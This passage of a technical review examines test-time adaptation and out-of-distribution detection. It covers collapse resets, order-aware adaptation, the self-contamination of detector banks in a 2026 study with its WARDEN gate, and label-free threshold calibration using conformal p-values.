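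| SAR with OriTTA's alarm | 38.5% | 3 |
| OriTTA | 42.0% | 4.6 |

SAR's own reset restores the weights from the start of the current corruption, and those weights may already be damaged. That could explain why the reset triggered thousands of times without solving the problem.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that scheduled resets are less effective because they also discard useful adaptation. But their table doesn't separate the effect of the reset rule from that of the training method, because it applies the schedule to EATA, which improved by 21 points, and the new alarm to SAR, which improved by 17. The schedule also suited this test poorly. It reset the model every 64,000 images, which at one image per step can mean up to 64,000 updates between resets, instead of RDumb's original 1,000. A fair comparison would test both kinds of reset on the same method and tune the interval for single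 images.

Their results also show why a few runs aren't enough to rule out collapse. On foggy images, a recent method called ReCAP averaged 39.2% accuracy over 100 runs but fell below 5% in 33 of them, which OriTTA never did. However, OriTTA hasn't been through a test as long as those of Press and colleagues, and Hwang and colleagues used only artificial corruptions.

### Learning from the order of inputs

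The order of the images alone can greatly change an adaptation method's accuracy. In the same study, EATA on a vision transformer was 59.9% accurate when the images were shuffled and 9.1% accurate when each class arrived as a block. SAR on the ResNet-50 did better with blocks (21.6%) than with shuffled images (12.7%).

Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, published in January 2026, use the order as information. Their method, OATTA, leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns how often one class follows another. For each input, it multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the probabilities expected from the previous input, then rescales the results to sum to one. Take a motion sensor worn by someone who has just been sitting (the numbers are invented):

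| Activity | Classifier alone | Expected after sitting | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sit | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Walk | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Run | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The classifier gives running a slightly higher probability than walking, but people rarely go straight from sitting to running, so OATTA predicts walking. It learns the transitions from the classifier's original probabilities, not the combined ones, so its corrections can't reinforce themselves. When order doesn't help predict the classifier's output, an optional gate shifts the weight back to the original probabilities.

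Across images, sensor readings and text, OATTA improved the average accuracy of unadapted models by 1.49 points. Tent alone gained 0.45 points, and Tent combined with OATTA gained 1.01. On these streams, using the order of the inputs with a frozen network worked better than combining it with weight updates, even though Tent reset every 100 inputs.

OATTA could make OOD detection worse. Suppose the sensor picks up an unknown activity, and the classifier correctly gives each known activity a probability of one third. The combined probabilities then equal the expected ones, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rises from 0.33 to 0.70 and the outlier looks like sitting. A system could avoid this by using the combined probabilities to choose the class and the classifier's original ones to detect outliers.

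### Accuracy and outlier detection can fail separately

The long-stream results above all measure class accuracy, but a model can keep or improve its accuracy while losing its ability to detect outliers. This happened with Tent on CIFAR-10-C in Yu and colleagues' STAMP experiments, which measured both, and monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss.

The opposite can also happen. On ImageNet, AUTO improved outlier detection but reduced its ResNet-50's accuracy. These streams were much shorter than those of Press and colleagues, so they don't show whether the defences against collapse also preserve detection over months. EATA detected outliers well in Gao and colleagues' tests, but those were short too.

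OriTTA's alarm would miss the kind of loss in outlier detection seen with Tent. It goes off when the network assigns many stored inputs to the same class, but a network can classify every stored input correctly and still be too confident about outliers. To catch this, an operator would have to keep known outliers alongside the reserve of known ID examples and check regularly that the detector still separates the two. This check would cover only the kinds of outlier the operator has collected.

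### Which defences also work for a bank

Some of these defences can also protect a detector that updates only a bank. Full resets are the easiest to apply. Resetting the bank to its initial contents restores the original detector exactly and does not affect the classifier.

The reset interval is hard to choose because a bank of outliers may fill much more slowly than a network adapts. If 1% of inputs are OOD, filling OODD's 2,048 slots with real outliers takes at least 204,800 inputs. A reset every 64,000 inputs would clear the bank after only about 640 outliers had arrived.

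Resetting when an alarm goes off avoids this, but OriTTA's test doesn't work here because a frozen network always classifies the stored inputs the same way. The alarm has to use the detector's decisions instead, for example by checking how many of the stored inputs the detector still accepts.

Random restoration could work better for a bank than for a network. Bank entries are separate, so restoring one to its initial contents can't disrupt weights that depend on each other. If each entry had a 0.1% chance of replacement per step, a wrong entry would last 1,000 steps on average. But real outliers would disappear at the same rate, so the method suits streams where new outliers arrive often.

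An ID bank with a fixed number of slots per class works much like balanced replay, because a long run of trucks can't push out the other classes. An outlier bank has no true classes to balance, although AdaNeg's rows for negative labels do something similar. The running averages in AdaptOD and DART are similar to a slowly averaged teacher. They reduce the effect of individual mistakes but can still drift if the mistakes continue.

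EATA's penalty has no direct equivalent for a bank, which has no weights to keep near their original values. The closest match is AdaNeg's final score, to which the bank contributes so little that the score stays close to the frozen model's.

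## The 2026 self-poisoning study: how a bank fills with the detector's own mistakes

A bank of suspected outliers can fill with ID inputs when real outliers are rare, as AdaNeg's results at low OOD shares showed. Balachandran's July 2026 preprint measures the extent of this contamination on many kinds of data and proposes an admission rule to prevent it.

### The streams and the detectors

The study covers 96 settings, each combining a network, a set of known classes and a source of outliers. The networks are image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, general-purpose image models such as CLIP, a language model that classifies film reviews, and a model for scanned documents. Balachandran kept only settings in which the frozen detector had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.995, so that updating had room to improve or worsen it.

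The networks never change, so Balachandran computed the features of every input once and replayed them as streams in which 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of inputs were OOD. The OOD inputs arrived either at random or in clusters, as when a faulty camera sends many strange images in a row. With five random seeds, this makes 96 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 3,840 runs. Balachandran later repeated all of them once, with five seeds that had not been used in developing the study.

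The frozen baseline uses the nearest-neighbour score. Two self-updating detectors build on it:

- The **OOD-bank detector** stores a fixed fraction of each batch, the inputs that look most like outliers. It scores an input by how much closer it is to known ID examples than to the stored outliers.
- The **ID-bank detector** stores the fixed fraction that looks most like ID data.

Balachandran calls them "OODD-style" and "AdaODD-style", but both differ from the original methods in ways that matter later. When a bank is full, new entries replace the oldest ones.

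### How a batch without outliers poisons the bank

Suppose the OOD-bank detector stores 10% of each batch of 64 inputs, rounded up to seven. If a batch contains no outliers, the detector still stores seven inputs, perhaps trucks photographed at dusk. Other dark trucks in the next batch resemble these entries, so their scores fall and the detector is more likely to store them too.

The first problem is that the fixed fraction forces the detector to store ID inputs when it has no outliers to store. The second is a feedback loop, in which the stored inputs make similar ones look like outliers.

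### The impurity update

Suppose a bank has *n* entries, of which *m* are wrong. Its impurity is *m*/*n*. If the detector adds *s* entries, of which *w* are wrong, the new impurity is

> (*m* + *w*) / (*n* + *s*)

For example, if 5 of 100 entries are wrong and 8 of the next 10 are wrong too, the impurity rises from 5% to 13/110 = 11.8%. Subtracting the old impurity gives the size of the change:

> change = *s*/(*n* + *s*) × (*w*/*s* − *m*/*n*)

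The term in brackets is the impurity of the new entries (80%) minus that of the bank (5%). The factor in front, 10/110, is the fraction of the enlarged bank that is new. Their product is 6.8 percentage points.

The same ten entries would raise the impurity of a 1,000-entry bank from 5% to only 5.7%. A larger bank therefore changes more slowly, but its impurity will still end up near 80% if 80% of new entries continue to be wrong.

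### Where impurity settles

The feedback loop makes the new entries' error rate depend on the bank's impurity. Balachandran models this with a straight line:

> *q* = *a* + *b* × impurity

Here *q* is the expected fraction of new entries that are wrong, *a* is its value when the bank is clean, and *b* measures how strongly *q* rises with impurity. The impurity stops changing when the new entries are as impure as the bank, so setting *q* equal to the impurity gives an equilibrium of *a*/(1 − *b*).

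With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5, the equilibrium impurity is 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 10%. At an impurity of 5%, 7.5% of new entries are wrong, so the impurity rises, and at 20%, 15% are wrong, so it falls. Without feedback (*b* = 0), the impurity would settle at 5%, so the feedback doubles it. If *b* is 1 or more and *a* is above zero, no equilibrium exists below 100%, and the bank eventually fills with wrong entries.

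Balachandran fitted the line to 4.3 million additions to OOD banks and found *a* = 0.048 and *b* = 0.947. The slope, *b*, was almost the same for all four kinds of network, ranging from 0.944 to 0.947. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.945, the equilibrium is 0.05/0.055, or about 91%.

The paper describes this as complete poisoning and says that *a* was at least 1 − *b* in every setting, which would make the equilibrium 100%. But in its own fitted values, *a* is smaller than 1 − *b* for three of the four kinds of network (0.045 or 0.046, compared with 0.053), so their equilibria are between 85% and 87%. The difference hardly matters in practice, because an OOD bank that is 85% ID is already close to useless, but it shows how sensitive the formula is when *b* is close to 1. With *a* = 0.05, changing *b* from 0.94 to 0.95 moves the equilibrium from 83% to 100%.

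### What the wrong entries cost

In clustered streams with at most 10% OOD, the OOD-bank detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than the frozen baseline's, and more than 90% of its bank was ID. With the held-out seeds, the average drop was 0.114, 93% of the bank was ID, and the detector did worse than the baseline in 84% of runs. Balachandran attributes the smaller drop to the choice of seeds. The held-out figure is safer to use, especially because the abstract gives 0.163 as the largest drop while the body gives it as the mean.

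The damage was most consistent at the lowest OOD share. In clustered streams with 1% OOD, all 96 settings got worse, one of them by 0.41. On outliers that resembled the known classes, the detector did worse than chance.

An operator might not notice this failure. The detector flagged almost nothing, so its false-alarm rate fell towards zero and its output looked the same as it would on a stream without outliers. The paper doesn't explain why the detector flagged so little. One might expect it to flag more, because the loop makes ID inputs look more like outliers.

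The ID-bank detector had a much smaller mean loss, 0.028 on the held-out seeds. When outliers are rare, nearly every input that looks ID is ID, so a fixed fraction of the most familiar inputs contains few mistakes. At a 1% OOD share, the ID bank's impurity stayed close to zero.

Balachandran also varied the fraction of each batch that the detectors store, using 12 settings and clustered streams with 1% or 5% OOD. A run counts as harmed if updating lowered its AUROC:

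| Fraction stored | OOD bank: mean AUROC loss | OOD bank: runs harmed | ID bank: mean AUROC loss | ID bank: runs harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.082 | 61% | −0.001 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.151 | 79% | 0.002 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.286 | 92% | 0.010 | 15% |
| 30% | 0.307 | 92% | 0.014 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.367 | 99% | 0.019 | 14% |

Storing fewer inputs reduces the harm, but the OOD bank still caused harm in all 12 settings at every fraction tested. The smallest fraction takes four inputs from each batch of 64, but at a 1% OOD share a batch contains less than one outlier on average. Balachandran didn't test a fraction below the OOD share, where the detector would at least have enough outliers to choose from.

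### Why the fewest outliers do the most damage

A rule that stores a fixed fraction of each batch would fill an OOD bank with ID inputs even if the detector ranked every outlier correctly. At a 1% OOD share, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 outliers on average. If the detector stores seven inputs per batch, at least 91% of them must be ID on average.

Clustering makes this worse. A batch made up entirely of outliers can still contribute only seven entries, and every other batch contributes seven ID inputs. The table gives the fraction of wrong entries for a perfect detector that stores seven of every 64 inputs, assuming that clustered outliers fill whole batches:

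| OOD share | Random arrival | Clustered arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 55% | 95% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |

These figures are calculated, not taken from the study, but they are close to Balachandran's measurements. In clustered streams with at most 10% OOD, the measured impurity was above 90%, and the calculation gives at least 90% without any feedback or ranking errors.

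Balachandran also fitted the line separately for each OOD share. The last column is the equilibrium that the fitted values imply:

| OOD share | *a* | *b* | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

Without feedback, the impurity would settle at *a*, so the difference between *a* and the equilibrium is what the loop adds. At 1% OOD, the loop adds only three percentage points, from 94% to 97%, so Balachandran attributes the collapse at this share to forced admissions. At 10% OOD, the loop appears to raise the impurity from 17% to 74%.

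### A slope near one doesn't prove feedback

The slope *b* may overstate the feedback, because a bank's impurity is the average error rate of its past additions. Streams with a high error rate end up with impure banks even if a bank's contents don't affect what is added later.

Suppose two streams have no feedback, and a constant share of new entries is wrong, 95% in one and 20% in the other. Each bank's impurity settles at that same share, so a line fitted to both streams passes through (20%, 20%) and (95%, 95%) and has a slope of exactly 1.

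The 4.3 million additions come from streams with very different OOD shares, so the slope should be near 1 with or without a loop. In a related point, Balachandran attributes the near-identical slopes to the admission rule and not to the networks. The ID bank shows how misleading the combined slope can be. Its slope was 1.006, which should mean complete poisoning, yet its AUROC barely fell.

The speed of the collapse is also hard to reconcile with the combined line. At a 1% OOD share, the bank was more than 90% ID within a few batches. With *a* = 0.048 and *b* = 0.947, a clean bank would need about 13 batches to get halfway to equilibrium, even if every batch replaced the whole bank. The line fitted to 1% OOD streams matches this speed much better, because it predicts that 94% of the first entries are wrong.

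Fitting each OOD share separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because each fit still mixes easy outliers with hard ones. In a clustered stream, a long run without outliers also raises both the bank's impurity and the error rate of new entries, so the two rise together even if neither affects the other. A direct test would give the same batch to several copies of the detector whose banks differ only in impurity and count how many ID inputs each copy stores.

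The paper's claim to predict when collapse begins is weaker than it sounds. Balachandran defines the critical OOD share as the lowest at which the equilibrium impurity reaches 50%, and reports that the predicted share was within a factor of about three of the observed one in all 96 settings. But the observed share was about 1%, the lowest tested, and because impurity is highest when outliers are rarest, the prediction was almost certain to fall there too.

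### A gate that consults only a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, is an admission rule that uses a fixed score to compare each input with a reserve of known ID examples (1,500 in the experiments). The rule doesn't use the bank's contents, so wrong entries can't cause more to be admitted.

WARDEN first computes a **p-value**, which measures how unusual the input would be if it were ID:

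> *p* = (1 + number of reserve examples that look at least as unusual) / 1,501

If four reserve examples look at least as unusual as the input, *p* is 5/1,501, or 0.003. An ID input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it gets a p-value this low only about 0.3% of the time.

WARDEN then converts the p-value into an **e-value**, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for ID inputs and is large for unusual ones:

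> *e* = 0.1 × *p*^(−0.9)

| Reserve examples at least as unusual | p-value | e-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0007 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.0013 | 39 |
| 7 | 0.0053 | 11 |
| 74 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

The advantage of e-values is that the next step remains valid when the inputs in a batch depend on each other, as consecutive video frames do. WARDEN looks for the largest number *k* such that *k* inputs in the batch all have an e-value of at least

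> 64 / (0.1 × *k*) = 640/*k*

and stores those inputs. Here 64 is the batch size and 0.1 is the tolerated fraction of wrong entries. If 20 inputs have e-values of at least 32, WARDEN stores all 20. If no value of *k* works, it stores nothing, which the fixed-fraction rule could never do.

The cut-off gets stricter as fewer inputs in the batch qualify. Even when the whole batch qualifies, each input needs an e-value of 10, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006.

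This means that with 1,500 reserve examples, WARDEN can't store a single outlier from a batch, however strange it is, which the paper doesn't discuss. No e-value can exceed 72 with a reserve of that size, and 640/*k* is below 72 only when *k* is at least 9, so WARDEN stores either nothing from a batch or at least nine inputs. If 1% of inputs are OOD and arrive at random, a batch will almost never contain nine outliers, and the bank will stay nearly empty. Storing a single outlier from a batch of 64 would require a reserve of about 17,000 examples.

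### What the gate achieved and what it guarantees

In the 4,800 standard runs, the impurity of WARDEN's bank never exceeded 0.111, compared with more than 0.9 for the OOD bank without a gate. The maximum probably came from a bank with one mistake among nine entries, since 1/9 ≈ 0.111. In the repeat with held-out seeds, six runs ended above 0.111, all with fewer than ten entries in the bank.

The experiments measured much lower impurity than the theorem guarantees. At these settings, the theorem limits wrong entries to an average of 0.62 per batch, whatever the bank already contains. At a 1% OOD share, a batch has only 0.64 real outliers on average, so even if WARDEN stored every one of them, impurity could reach 0.62/(0.62 + 0.64), or 49%, without violating the guarantee.

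A second guarantee keeps the expected fraction of wrong entries among each batch's additions at or below 10%, counting a batch with no additions as zero. Balachandran points out that this doesn't limit the bank's impurity in the long run. A gate could store nothing from most batches and only ID inputs from a few, which would meet the guarantee but leave the bank entirely wrong.

Both guarantees also require the reserve to resemble current ID inputs. Balachandran took the reserve from the same test data as the stream, whereas a deployed system usually has only older data. If the known classes have changed since that data was collected, more ID inputs will look unusual and pass the gate, as Balachandran acknowledges. The low impurity therefore applies to a fresh reserve, and keeping a reserve fresh requires new inputs that someone has confirmed to be ID.

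It is also unclear whether WARDEN outperforms the fixed-fraction rule because it ignores the bank or because it can store nothing from a batch. Balachandran emphasises the first reason, but at a 1% OOD share the fitted feedback is almost zero, so the second must matter far more. A rule that ignored the bank but stored seven inputs per batch would still fill it with ID inputs. Testing that rule, along with one that used the bank but could store nothing, would separate the two effects.

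### A clean bank that adds no detection

WARDEN's AUROC was identical to the frozen baseline's in every run because WARDEN ranks inputs with the baseline's score. Balachandran says the match results from this design choice and is not evidence of good performance.

The bank affects only the decision to flag an input. WARDEN divides its false-alarm budget of 10% in half, spending 5% on the frozen score and 5% on a check of how close the input is to the bank. To find out whether the bank helps, Balachandran ran two variants that stored exactly the same inputs but ignored the bank when flagging:

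- Compared with the frozen score at a 5% budget, WARDEN caught almost the same share of outliers, 62.6% against 62.3% on average. The median gain was zero.
- Compared with the frozen score at the full 10% budget, WARDEN caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer outliers.

The frozen detector would therefore have caught more outliers with the same budget. WARDEN raised fewer false alarms (5.7% of ID inputs, against 9.9%), but the 5% variant shows that an operator can get nearly the same result by lowering the budget and removing the bank.

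On these features, updating the banks did not improve the ranking even without wrong pseudo-labels, so poisoning isn't the only reason for the lack of benefit. Adding thousands of real ID examples to the ID bank changed AUROC by less than 0.005. Scoring inputs by their closeness to stored outliers lowered AUROC even when the OOD bank was clean.

### How far the results apply to OODD and AdaODD

This finding conflicts with the original methods' results. Yang, Zhu and colleagues report that OODD raised AUROC on far outliers from 0.824 to 0.936 with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. Both studies used ResNet-18 classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark and several of the same outlier datasets, so the choice of data can't easily explain the difference.

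One possible cause is whitening. Balachandran first transformed the features so that every direction had the same spread in the training data, and limited the claim of no ranking gain to features prepared this way. Whitening changes which inputs are close together and could remove the clusters of similar outliers that an OOD bank relies on.

The "OODD-style" detector also differs from OODD in how it fills its bank:

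| | Balachandran's OOD bank | OODD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additions per batch | a fixed fraction | only inputs more extreme than the weakest entry, once the queue is full |
| Score that decides entry | depends on the bank | depends only on fixed ID examples |
| Entry replaced when full | the oldest | the one that looks most ID |
| Initial contents | not stated | artificial outliers |

A run of batches without outliers can push every real outlier out of Balachandran's bank. In OODD, an ID input can replace a real outlier only if it looks less like the known classes than the outlier does. OODD also has no feedback loop at entry. ID inputs can still fill many of its slots when outliers are rare, but the collapse in this study doesn't show how much that would harm OODD. OODD's own test with about 1% OOD doesn't show this either, because the outliers arrived at random and the test covered only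 ten batches.

The "AdaODD-style" detector is less like the original. It stores only suspected ID inputs, whereas AdaODD also stores suspected outliers and gives them extra weight. Zhang and colleagues expected little from the ID entries, so we can infer almost nothing about AdaODD from the mild harm to Balachandran's ID bank. AdaODD may be more vulnerable, because it decides what to store using scores computed from the current bank. But it stores inputs that cross a threshold instead of a fixed fraction, so when a batch contains no outliers, the number of suspected outliers it adds can't exceed the number of false alarms.

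Zhang and colleagues saw a reversed ranking when a detector collected its own outliers. This resembles Balachandran's result but doesn't replicate it. If that test used streams made only of outliers, as their main tests appear to have done, ID inputs in the OOD bank can't have caused the reversal.

Balachandran, an independent researcher, did the study alone and promises to release the code and results once a journal accepts the paper. Nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent replication yet. The study's strengths are that Balachandran ran the held-out seeds only once, against criteria fixed in advance, and reports in detail the bank's failure to improve detection. However, the 96 settings share networks and datasets, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. All the features were also computed in advance, so the results don't cover detectors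 that retrain their networks, as AUTO does.

OODD's code is already public, so other researchers could run the original method on clustered streams with 1% OOD data without waiting for Balachandran's code. They could run it with and without whitening and record the bank's impurity after each batch. This would show whether OODD also collapses and whether whitening explains the missing gains.

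## Setting the alarm threshold without labels

A detector's threshold can be wrong even if a team switches off all updating to avoid self-poisoning. Balachandran set thresholds on training data to flag 10% of ID inputs, but on test data they flagged 19.4%, nearly twice as many false alarms as planned. The ratio of actual to planned false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 across the four kinds of network. An oracle threshold, set on known ID inputs from the test data, flagged 10.0%.

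The test features had a different spread from the training features. Re-centring the training features on the test average closed none of the gap. Rescaling them as well closed about 75% of it, but this used the true averages and spreads of the test data, which a deployed system doesn't know. Estimating those values from the stream closed only about 38%, which would leave the false-alarm rate at nearly 16%.

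Balachandran calls this drift, but the training and test images of a benchmark such as CIFAR-10 come from the same source. A more likely cause is that the network and the whitening step fit the training data more closely than new data. If so, a team could avoid much of the error by holding back some ID data from training and using it to set the threshold. Even this threshold will go out of date once fog or a new camera changes how the known classes look.

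### What a conformal p-value promises

WARDEN's p-values, which rank an input against a reserve of known ID examples, can also set an alarm threshold. If the reserve resembles current ID inputs, flagging every input with *p* ≤ 0.10 gives a false-alarm rate of about 10%, however well the score detects outliers.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this is an average over all the reserves a team might have drawn. The real rate typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points with a single reserve of 99 examples, and by less than one point with 1,500. They also construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen fraction of reserves, such as 95%, but these sometimes miss more outliers.

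A larger reserve doesn't help if the known classes have changed, because the detector then flags too many ID inputs.

### How CDC corrects the percentile

Recent inputs from the stream show what the known classes look like now, but they also include outliers. Balachandran's method, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), sets the threshold on these inputs and allows for the outliers by flagging a smaller share of inputs. It doesn't need to identify which inputs are in-distribution (ID).

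CDC takes a window of *n* recent inputs and computes their p-values against the old reserve. It then makes three calculations:

> estimated OOD share = 1 − (number of p-values above 0.5) / (0.5 × *n*)
>
> upper bound = estimated OOD share + 2√(log(2/η) / 2*n*)
>
> share to flag = α × (1 − upper bound) − √(log(2/η) / 2*n*) − 1/*n*

Here α is the allowed false-alarm rate and η is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The first formula comes from Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*.

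Suppose the window has 4,000 inputs, the target is 10%, and 1,800 of the p-values are above 0.5. About half of ID inputs should have p-values that high, so the window contains roughly 3,600 ID inputs, and the estimated OOD share is 10%. The upper bound is 4.3 percentage points higher, at 14.3%. CDC can then flag 10% × (1 − 0.143) = 8.6% of the stream. After subtracting a sampling margin of 2.2 points, it flags the most outlier-like 6.4%, or 256 of the 4,000 inputs. It applies the resulting threshold to the next batch and then refreshes the window.

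The correction covers the worst case, in which every flagged input is ID. If ID inputs make up 90% of the stream and CDC flags 8.6% of it, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 8.6/90, or 9.5%.

The margins make small windows impractical. With the same estimate and a window of 1,000 inputs, CDC would flag only 3.7% of the stream, and with a window of 200 it would flag nothing. But CDC reacts more slowly with larger windows. A camera that takes one picture per second needs more than an hour to fill a window of 4,000.

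### The assumption behind the estimate

The upper bound has to be at least as high as the real OOD share. Drift in the known classes usually helps because it makes ID inputs look more unusual. Fewer of them then have p-values above 0.5, so CDC overestimates the OOD share. Overestimating is safe because it makes CDC flag fewer inputs.

Outliers that look like typical ID inputs lower the estimate. Suppose the 4,000 inputs include 400 outliers, 80 of which have p-values above 0.5. Without drift, 1,880 inputs would have p-values above 0.5, and the estimated outlier share would be 6%, below the true 10%. If drift pushed 100 ID inputs below 0.5, the estimate would be 11%. On average, the estimate is at least the true share if drift pushes at least as many ID inputs below 0.5 as there are outliers above it.

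Nobody can check this condition without labels. Balachandran therefore also offers a version in which the operator sets a maximum OOD share in advance. It needs no assumption about what the outliers look like, as long as their real share stays below that maximum.

### What CDC achieved

Balachandran tested CDC on 1,695 runs in which the old threshold had a false-alarm rate of at least 12% and at most 10% of inputs were OOD. CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. It caught a median of 66.5% as many OOD inputs as the oracle threshold did, ranging from 59% for text to 78% for general-purpose image models. On held-out seeds, the corresponding figures were 4.3% and 63%.

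Choosing runs with clear drift favours CDC, since drift keeps its estimate high enough. However, about half of the runs had clustered outliers, which break the assumption that the inputs in a window are independent, and CDC met the target in all of those too. Balachandran proves a version of the guarantee for clusters, but it is too conservative to use. With clusters of up to 100 inputs in a window of 4,000, its sampling margin is about 40 percentage points, so a detector with a 10% target would flag nothing.

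CDC used less than half of its allowed false alarms, which explains part of its lower detection rate. Another limit comes from the formula itself. This table shows the most CDC could catch with a window of 4,000, a correct estimate of the OOD share and a score that ranked every outlier below every ID input:

| OOD share | Share of stream flagged | Most outliers CDC could catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
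| 1% | 7.3% | 100% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 64% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 5% |

These results are calculated, not measured. When outliers become more common, CDC flags fewer inputs, so a drop in alarms could be a sign of more outliers. An operator should also monitor the estimated OOD share. A sudden influx of outliers is less of a problem at first, because the threshold is still based on data from before the influx.

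### A simpler rule that may do as well

A detector could also flag the lowest-scoring 10% of the recent stream without correcting for outliers. The share it flags is a weighted average:

> 10% = ID share × false-alarm rate + OOD share × share of outliers caught

When the threshold flags 10% of the stream, the false-alarm rate is below 10% if the detector flags OOD inputs at a higher rate than ID inputs. This rate can exceed 10% only if the detector is worse than chance at that threshold. Even then, if 10% of the stream is OOD, the rate can't exceed 10%/0.9, or 11.1%, apart from sampling error.

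CDC's correction for the OOD share therefore prevents about one extra percentage point of false alarms, in a case that should be rare. In the earlier example, it reduces flagged inputs from 400 to 256. Most of CDC's benefit over the old threshold probably comes from using the current stream. Balachandran's comparison doesn't include the simpler rule, which would be easy to add.

### Two worlds with the same stream

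No method can always set the right alarm threshold without labels. Balachandran proves this by constructing two cases that need different thresholds but produce the same unlabelled stream.

Suppose a detector for vehicles has a threshold that flags the lowest-scoring 10% of ID inputs, mostly trucks photographed at dusk. These inputs are the ID tail. Now consider 10,000 new inputs in two different worlds:

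- **Contamination:** The known classes haven't changed, but 5% of the inputs are an unknown kind of vehicle whose scores follow the same distribution as the ID tail. There are 9,500 ID inputs, 950 of them below the old threshold, and all 500 outliers are below it too.
- **Drift:** There are no outliers, but the days have become shorter and more trucks appear at dusk. All 10,000 inputs are ID, and 1,450 of them are below the old threshold.

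Both worlds have 1,450 inputs below the old threshold, with the same distribution of scores. A procedure without labels cannot distinguish them, so it must choose its threshold the same way in both.

In the drift scenario, every alarm is false, so a 10% target allows at most 1,000 alarms. The procedure has to lower its threshold until it flags only 1,000 of the 1,450 inputs in the tail, or 69%.

In the contamination scenario, the same threshold flags the same 1,000 scores. Because the outliers and the ID tail have the same distribution, the threshold flags 69% of each and catches only 345 of the 500 outliers. With labels, an operator could have kept the old threshold and caught all 500 while still flagging only 10% of the ID inputs.

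With an allowed false-alarm rate of α and an OOD share of π, the highest possible detection rate is

> α / (π + α(1 − π))

The denominator is the fraction of the stream in the enlarged tail, and α is the fraction that the procedure is allowed to flag. In the example, the simpler rule from the previous section reaches this ceiling because it flags exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs.

These are the ceilings for α = 10%, with CDC's median detection rate relative to the oracle:

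| OOD share | Ceiling | CDC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.917 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.690 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.526 | 0.54 |

CDC beat the ceiling at 5% and 10%, which is possible because the theorem sets this ceiling only for outliers that look like the ID tail. If every house number scored far below every truck, a detector could catch all the house numbers with few false alarms. Balachandran describes CDC as approaching the ceiling in the abstract, but later accepts that this doesn't make CDC close to optimal on the benchmarks.

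The limit also applies only to procedures that must keep their false-alarm rate under this kind of drift. An operator who knows from another source that the known classes haven't changed can keep the old threshold. A second measurement could also help if it separated the unknown vehicles from trucks at dusk.

The underlying problem predates test-time adaptation. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studied detectors that learn from an unlabelled sample that may contain outliers. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) credits that paper with the point that data alone can't determine how much of a mixture comes from each source. For example, a stream with 10% outliers, half of which look exactly like ID inputs, is indistinguishable from one with 5% outliers, none of which look like ID inputs.

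### Recalibrating when there are no outliers

The problem is easier if every input belongs to a known class. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) studied this case in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples* for prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. On ImageNet-Sketch, a dataset of drawings, sets designed to contain the correct class 90% of the time did so only 64% or 38% of the time, depending on the method used to build them.

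Their method, QTC, uses the classifier's confidence to estimate how much the data has changed. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and the least confident 10% of the new images have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) below 0.30. If only 2% of the original images were below 0.30, QTC recalibrates on the original labelled images with a target error rate of 2%. This makes the prediction sets larger, which should bring their error rate on the new images closer to 10%. QTC makes a second estimate from the most confident images and uses whichever target is stricter.

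QTC greatly reduced the errors caused by several kinds of shift, and in some cases almost eliminated them. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that a version of it works for a simple two-class model, but acknowledge that no method is guaranteed to work in general.

Outliers would cause QTC to set the wrong error target because they also lower confidence. If the known classes hadn't changed but 10% of the stream were outliers, all with lower confidence than any ID image, QTC would set its error target to zero. Its prediction sets would then contain every class, so they would never miss the true class of an ID image but would give no information about which class it was.

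Later methods also depend on the shift being limited. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts prediction sets using the model's uncertainty on the new data and reports results close to those of methods that use labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on pseudo-labels and proves a coverage guarantee that holds only if the features of each class move by a limited amount.

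For outlier detection, *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives more weight to examples in the reserve whose kind has become more common. If trucks at dusk were 1% of the old ID data and are 3% of the new, each one in the reserve counts three times. This requires knowing how the ID data has changed, and in the two-world example the stream doesn't contain that information.

### When the reserve contains outliers

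*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) considers the reverse problem, in which the known classes stay the same but some outliers have got into the reserve. This usually makes alarms too rare. Suppose a reserve of 1,000 examples includes 50 outliers, which have the lowest scores. A 10% target puts the threshold at the 100th-lowest score. Only 50 of the 950 ID examples score at or below it, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

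Bashari and colleagues prove that contamination lowers the false-alarm rate in this way whenever the outliers in the reserve tend to score lower than the ID examples. The simpler rule above is also cautious because it uses the stream itself as a contaminated reserve.

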